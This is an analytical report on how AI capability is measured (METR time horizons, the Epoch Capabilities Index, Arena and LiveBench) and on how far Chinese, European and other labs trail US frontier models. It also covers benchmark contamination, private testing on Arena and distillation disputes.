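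The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less (METR, 2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. In METR's data, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

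METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is enormous. From public benchmarks, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. OpenAI's and Google's own figures for real work inside the companies are roughly 12 and 9 minutes, so Naam's estimate is 133 and 177 times as long. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the same models are compared. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from ECI scores, not a METR measurement, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These problems could account for part of the gap, but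 probably not all of it.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lab that trains its models mainly on work a computer can check will look stronger on the older tasks than on the new ones.

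METR doesn't test every model. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, so a model's absence from the chart isn't evidence that it is weak.

### Item response theory and the ECI

Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, makes it possible to compare models that have taken different tests. It estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In the simplest version, the chance that model i solves task j is

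P = σ(θi − δj)

where θi is the model's ability, δj is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function again. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One point more ability raises this to 73% and two points to 88%, while one point less lowers it to 27%. This is the Elo formula in different units, with a task in place of the second player. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR takes difficulty from human working times, whereas IRT works it out from which models fail.

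A small example treats each benchmark as one big task. Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and hasn't been tested on the hard one. Scores depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the easy benchmark's difficulty can be set to 0. A's 73% then means an ability of 1, and B's 88% means an ability of 2. A's 27% on the hard benchmark means that benchmark's difficulty is one point above A's ability, which makes it 2. B's ability is also 2, so the method predicts that B would score 50% there.

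Now suppose B takes the hard benchmark and scores 73%. The simple formula can't fit this result, because B is one point ahead of A on the easy benchmark and two points ahead on the hard one. The ECI solves the problem by giving each benchmark a slope, α, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = σ(αj × (θi − δj))

If the easy benchmark has a slope of 1 and the hard one a slope of 2, A and B still have abilities of 1 and 2, and the hard benchmark's difficulty becomes 1.5. A's expected score on the hard benchmark is then σ(2 × (1 − 1.5)) = σ(−1), or 27%, and B's is σ(2 × (2 − 1.5)) = σ(1), or 73%, which match their actual scores. With dozens of models and benchmarks, no solution fits every score exactly, so Epoch AI looks for the values that come closest overall.

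The units are still arbitrary, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would give the same predictions. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and B were those two models, an ability of θ would convert to an ECI of 110 + 20θ. The hard benchmark's difficulty would be 140, and any model that scored 50% on it would have an ECI of about 140.

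The formula also explains why saturated tests rank models poorly. With a slope of 1, a one-point gain in ability raises a model's score by 23 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only 1.1 if it starts at 98.2%. A small difference between two scores near the top, or near zero, can therefore reflect a large difference in ability, or none. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the mid-2026 Artificial Analysis index to models from 2023 and found their order unreliable because nearly all of them scored badly.

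scaling01 prefers the ECI to a weighted average because nobody sets its weights by hand and models don't all have to take the same tests. Somebody still decides which benchmarks go in, though, and a collection full of mathematics will favour models that are good at mathematics. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which suits a model like Mistral Large 4 poorly. In practice the two indices mostly agree. scaling01 found them highly correlated, and used Kimi K3's score on one to predict 158.3 on the other. Epoch AI later put it at 157.3.

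These are the highest scores for five labs in Epoch AI's data as of September 1, 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Muse Wonder came out:

| Lab | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

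Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less than a point, and each interval is about six points wide, so the data don't show which of the two was ahead. The gap of more than five points between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is probably real, although their intervals just overlap. Scores also change as new results come in. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in one release of Epoch AI's data and 146.1 in another, though the model hadn't changed.

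Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. On the hard benchmark in the example, 14 points would lift a score from 50% to 80%. Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. A METR study of the lab estimates that capabilities are now advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

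### Where to draw the line

None of these scales has a natural threshold for frontier status. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, describes a score of 50 on the Artificial Analysis index as the unofficial mark of "frontier class". *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 on an earlier, ten-test version of the index. When Artificial Analysis published version 4.1 in June, no open-weight model scored above 44, so GLM-5 no longer met the mark. Muse Wonder, which Patience places at the frontier, scored 44 in November and would also have fallen short.

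A cut-off relative to the leader, like the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month limit, avoids this problem, but the leader now changes often. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year after March 2023, and that no model since has held first place for much more than three months.

The number of labs that qualify depends heavily on the time limit chosen. In mid-August 2026, a model needed an ECI score of 150 to match the best model of a year earlier, and ten labs had a model that good. With a six-month limit, the required score was 156.2, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Moonshot and Alibaba reached. xAI missed it by less than a tenth of a point, on a score with an interval almost four points wide. With a three-month limit, the required score was 161.7, and only Anthropic and OpenAI reached it.

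## How far behind the frontier are labs outside the United States?

On most broad tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 performed about as well as models that American labs had released four to eight months earlier. Estimates for individual models range from about one to eight months because evaluators choose different tests and define the gap differently. Labs outside the United States and China are further behind, unless Google DeepMind is counted as British.

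### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking gap, or lag, is how long ago the leaders reached a trailing model's current level. Published figures are nearly always lags. The forward-looking gap is how long the trailing lab will take to reach the leaders' current level. As scaling01 points out, this is a forecast, so it depends on guesses about each side's future chips, staff and rate of progress.

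A lab's lag behind the leaders equals the time it needs to reach their current score only if both improve at the same steady rate. Suppose the leaders score 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and have been gaining 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. A lab at 153 is six months behind, because the leaders scored 153 six months ago. If that lab also gains 14 points a year, it will reach 160 in six months. If it gains only 7, it will need a year, and by then the leaders will be at 174 if they keep their pace.

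Scores rise in jumps, so a new Chinese model usually scores between two older American ones. The lag is longer if measured from the release of the weaker American model than from that of the stronger one. Another method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. This reduces the effect of release timing, but trend lines respond slowly, so a lab that has just made a real leap will look further behind than it is.

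A lab's lag also grows by a month every month until it releases a better model. A model that was four months behind at launch will be ten months behind half a year later. Evaluators usually test a model within weeks of its release, so most figures for single models measure the lag when it is smallest.

None of these measures predicts what would happen if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this matters more than the size of the gap to anyone weighing a slowdown, because part of the Chinese labs' progress comes from American models and smuggled chips.

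### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed much like GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

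CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields. It built one of them, PortBench, which tests how well a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains hacking puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract reasoning problems.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
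| Software | PortBench (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

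DeepSeek V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests and beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points or more on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, all of which DeepSeek's report left out. The mathematics contests are nearly saturated, so they could not have shown a large gap even if one existed. A reader who saw only the mathematics and science results would conclude, as DeepSeek's report suggested, that the model was close to the frontier.

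To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory and put the models on an Elo-like scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each with a margin of 28 points. On this scale 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a lead of 460 points multiplies them by

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore succeeds about 93% of the time (odds of about 14 to 1). On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99% of the time, a difference that is easy to miss. If the two margins of error are independent, GPT-5.5's true odds of success are between about 11 and 18 times DeepSeek V4's.

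There are two reasons to distrust the result. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also writes the rules restricting China's access to American chips, so it has a stake in the result. It also relied partly on tests that outsiders can't inspect. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them for their results. It ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

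That answer deals with cherry-picking after the fact, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced to begin with. Each of the five fields gets equal weight, so the single cybersecurity test counts for as much as all three mathematics contests together, and CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek V4's score on that test from a subset of the tasks. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics and science could reasonably choose other weights and get a shorter lag. On the other hand, no lab can train on a private test, and DeepSeek V4 did badly on both private tests, only one of which belongs to the government. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the other, ARC-AGI-2.

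Tests of the same model's hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offer a partial check. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the model comparable on short tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a long simulated attack, the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity. Britain is an American ally, and the tests cover only one field, but UK AISI designed them separately. The results fit a lag of five to eight months much better than a lag of two.

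The same pattern had appeared half a year earlier. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93.1 on the SMT mathematics contest, against 91.8 for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of multi-step hacking tasks, it scored 40.0, against 73.5 for GPT-5.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared America's commanding lead "gone". Its evidence was Arena's votes, which put Kimi K3 first for front-end code and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar claim in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

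Other tests gave very different answers. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint set of hacking tests. The American average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
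| Arena, front-end code | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| ExploitBench (writing working exploits) | 32% | 76% on average |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Some of these scores can be used to estimate the lag in months. Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic had launched those two models 49 and 37 days before Kimi K3, respectively, which gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. When scaling01 fitted trend lines to the same index, the lag was 2.9 months.

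On the ECI, the lag was several times longer. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, which implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines gave 6.1 months. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 slightly higher, at 157.3. In its September data, the best American score was 156.2 in mid-February and 161.7 after GPT-5.5 Pro came out in late April, so American models passed Kimi K3's level between those dates, three to five months before its launch.

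The projected gap was even longer. scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. The trend line for all Chinese labs reaches that model's level in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. Moonshot's steeper trend line reaches it in December 2026. These dates are uncertain because Anthropic published only a score on its own version of the ECI, which scaling01 had to convert. Even so, they help explain how Kimi K3 could be close behind the models most people were using but much further behind the best model its American rivals had built.

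Some of the early excitement about Kimi K3 came from Moonshot's choice of tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks: 12 on agent tasks, 12 on images, 8 on coding, and 3 on reasoning and knowledge. By scaling01's count, none covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics. Even on these tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, the best released model, on only 12 of the 35. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. The coding results are stronger evidence because they included some long and demanding tests, and scaling01 accepts that Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier in coding.

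The Artificial Analysis index also suited Kimi K3 because it gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Kimi K3 benefited from extra computing too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that testers ran it at maximum effort, where it typically used far more text to reach an answer than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. The gap would be wider for customers who pay for each word of output or need quick replies.

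Kimi K3 compared worst with American models on hacking tests, which measure an ability that Arena voters don't see. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

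The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is of what the models can do, which for the American models is more than ordinary customers can use. The results were preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity score was based on ExploitBench alone, but the difference between zero and 20 is too large to be explained by noise.

Most people who looked at all the evidence put the gap near the ECI figure. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. Mowshowitz's median guess was six months, with a minimum of four. Kimi K3 can fairly be said to have caught up at writing web pages, but at little else outside coding.

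The gap between two countries is measured between their best labs, so it may not show how their other labs compare. Interconnects ranked Moonshot third in the world that July, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Z.ai came fifth, also ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Several American companies with far more money were therefore behind Chinese labs, even though the best American labs led.

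### Averages over many models

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. People often confuse this figure with Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap between open-weight and closed models, which includes models from any country. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts that gap at four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's previous estimate of October 2025.

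The seven-month and four-month figures cover different sets of models and different periods, so they don't conflict, and the difference between them isn't evidence that China is catching up. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but OpenAI and Google also publish weights, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. The country average also includes years when Chinese labs were much further behind.

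Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 ECI points, which would take the leaders about seven months to gain at 14 points a year, not four. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, shows how both figures can be right. It scored 151.6. The American leaders had been at about 150 since GPT-5 in August 2025, until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind if the lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro, but more than eight if it is counted from GPT-5. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, almost eight points higher. Counting from the first better model gives the shortest defensible lag, so the result is best read as a lower bound.

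Epoch AI suspects that the ECI overstates the capabilities of open-weight models, citing some evidence that their developers tune them more heavily to benchmarks than developers of closed models do. If so, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

In cybersecurity the gap has been narrowing. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for the older closed model with the most similar results. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Those comparisons give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

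UK AISI considers the network attack weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It also thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. More importantly, it cautions that a four-month lag behind models from February 2026 does not mean that open-weight models would match April's models by August. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. Kimi K3, tested in July, did not come close to matching April's models.

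Estimates of the lag also leave out price, and the models that are behind are often cheaper. At list prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found a smaller price advantage when it compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of the seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

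### Gaps given as percentages

Newspapers often prefer a percentage, which sounds more exact than a range of months and usually means less. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2026 that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena ratings that were 39 points apart. By the Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time:

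1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American lead is small, but a percentage is a poor way to measure it because the zero point of Elo ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction about who wins, but it would cut the lead from 2.7% to about 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to almost 9%. A near-tie among voters also doesn't imply a near-tie in ability, since many voters can't judge the hardest answers.

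Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, produced an even more widely quoted series of figures. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, *US AI lead over China falls to 3%, a record low* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's newest figure was 3%, down from 15% early in the year.

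All of these figures are based on LiveBench, a single collection of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the higher score, which Bloomberg Intelligence rounded to 3%. A percentage is valid here because a LiveBench score, unlike an Elo rating, has a real zero, but this one understates the difference. If the scores are shares of questions answered correctly, DeepSeek's model got 18.9% wrong and Anthropic's got 16.6% wrong, so DeepSeek's made about 14% more mistakes.

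The fall from 15% to 3% probably reflects Chinese progress on the kinds of question in LiveBench, though part of it may come from the leaders having less room to improve. The percentage can't be converted into months. LiveBench also lacks tasks like those in ExploitBench or FrontierMath, so it doesn't measure the areas where Kimi K3 trailed most. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the figure, cautioned that such rankings change.

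### The end of 2026

Chinese labs have kept releasing models since Kimi K3. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model that was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and it released GLM-5.4 on November 23. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, perform like models with two to three trillion. This claim is about efficiency and doesn't show how far GLM-5.4 trails the American models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

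In August 2026, Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". This was close to the estimates for Kimi K3 at its launch. By early December, seven to ten months had passed since the frontier first reached Kimi K3's level, based on Epoch AI's September scores. The summer estimates would therefore still hold only if a newer Chinese model supported them.

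In late November, Ahmed (2026) made a less favorable forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warning that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. That figure is the upper end of a forecast, not a measured lag. Ahmed's reasons are export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and American labs' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs.

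Some evidence suggests that these pressures are already causing delays. The Business Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but may now not release it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to restrict that access.

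Slower releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were no further behind the frontier at launch. If a lab's models are always four months behind at launch and it releases one every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten before the next release, averaging seven. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows from four months to sixteen, averaging ten. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, not counting any harm a chip shortage does to the models themselves.

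### Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf

Epoch AI states that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, but the data behind that claim list Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and Britain. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0 in those data, two points above GPT-5.2. If the lab counts as British, Britain had a model at the frontier a year ago. The data Epoch AI published with its later comparison of open and closed models list the lab as American only.

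Google DeepMind has since slipped. By September 2026 its best ECI score was almost identical to Kimi K3's. If it were counted as a British lab, Britain and China would have been about level.

Mistral, in France, is the only other European developer that regularly appears in these comparisons. Epoch AI gives its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, an ECI score of 134.9. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level in September 2024, so Mistral was about eight months behind, similar to DeepSeek V4's lag on CAISI's tests. But the score is very uncertain, and its lower limit of 124.9 is slightly below the score of the first version of GPT-4, which would put Mistral more than two years behind. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3, so the best Chinese lab was already ahead of Mistral.

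The distance looks larger on newer results. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, below several open Chinese models and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. Converting that gap into months would require results for older models on the same version of the index. But a model with less than half the leader's score isn't at the frontier under any definition that compares it with the best current models. scaling01 argues that Europe has the money and talent to take part but has shown no serious interest in doing so, which is harsh on Mistral but consistent with the scores.

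Artificial Analysis rated Mistral Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, so every model it had tested from Canada, Japan, South Korea or the Gulf states scored lower. These countries have capable developers, including Cohere in Canada, Sakana AI in Japan, LG and Upstage in South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of them was among the five labs whose ECI scores in August 2026 matched the best score from six months earlier.

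Evidence about these smaller developers is much thinner than evidence about China. Epoch AI concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier, and it needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score, so a lab can be missing because nobody has run enough tests on its models. The Artificial Analysis index uses English tests, so it doesn't measure how well a model built mainly for Japanese or Arabic speakers performs in those languages. Such a model may be the right choice for a ministry in Tokyo or a bank in Abu Dhabi even if it is far behind the frontier in general ability.

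## What can make a lab look nearer to the frontier, or further from it, than it is?

Every lag estimate assumes that test scores reflect ability and that a lab's best released model is the best it has. A lab will look stronger than it is if its model was trained on the test questions, or if it tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. It will look weaker than it is if it hasn't released its best model. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to classify because the resulting model's ability is real, but its developer might not have reached that level without the stronger model.

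### Contamination and held-out tasks

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. It is often accidental, because people copy popular benchmarks onto websites and labs train on text from the web. A contaminated model can recall an answer without working it out.

Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions have leaked, and a model can solve 60% of such questions unaided. If it remembers every leaked answer, it gets those 40 right plus 36 of the other 60, and scores 76%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, it would score about 60%. The new questions might be harder, so a careful tester gives both sets to several models. If most of them drop by five points and one drops by 16, contamination is a likely reason for the extra 11 points.

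Held-out benchmarks prevent most leaks by keeping the questions private, though testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on CAISI's two private tests than on most public ones, as you would expect if public test questions had leaked into its training data. But the private tests also measured different skills, so the gap doesn't prove that the public scores were inflated.

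Labs can also make a model look better than it is without training it on the test. Mowshowitz argues that benchmarks favour shallow tasks over deep ones, so a lab that concentrates on shallow tasks gets scores that overstate how useful its model is. Customers can guard against this by writing private tests based on their own work. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz says many coding companies now do this.

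### Private testing on Arena

Arena's visitors keep writing new requests, so memorised answers help little there. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could still get a flattering score by testing unreleased versions of a model anonymously and publishing a score only for the version they chose. They analysed 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, cast between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, plus 16 on Arena's separate ranking for images. Google tested ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few votes.

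Private testing can raise a model's Arena score because every score depends partly on who happens to vote. A developer that enters several identical copies of a model and keeps the highest score is keeping the luckiest one. If each score has a standard error of 10 points (a 95% interval of about 20 points either way), the highest of two scores will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

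Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less convincing because the paper gives the gain as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another.

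Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test privately, and that Cohere had tested nine models that year, more than OpenAI or xAI.

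An 11-point lead over another model corresponds to winning 51.6% of the votes between them, and a 50-point lead to winning 57%. Arena is right that the two copies' scores were statistically indistinguishable, but a developer that could choose the higher-scoring copy would still have gained four places without improving its model. Arena is also right that new votes remove the luck. But a lab that tests 27 different versions also learns what kind of answer voters like, and new votes don't remove that advantage.

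Llama 4 is the best-known example. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that the public could download to its leaderboard. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a developer tested 27 versions and released one that ranked second.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people had voted on the released version. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also requires developers who want a score listed before release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. Developers can still test several versions and keep the results private. Singh and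 colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate the answers. The teacher can also grade the student's own answers, and the developer trains the student to earn high grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a rival's model without permission.

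In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

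The accusations grew over the summer. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone and said the company had used Claude's outputs to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies that month. On September 30, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) put the scale at 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts.

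Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, which rest on internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched senior Moonshot staff. But only Anthropic and its partners hold those records. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement.

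The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted a Chinese industry researcher who called distillation a common technique. China rejected Kratsios's claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

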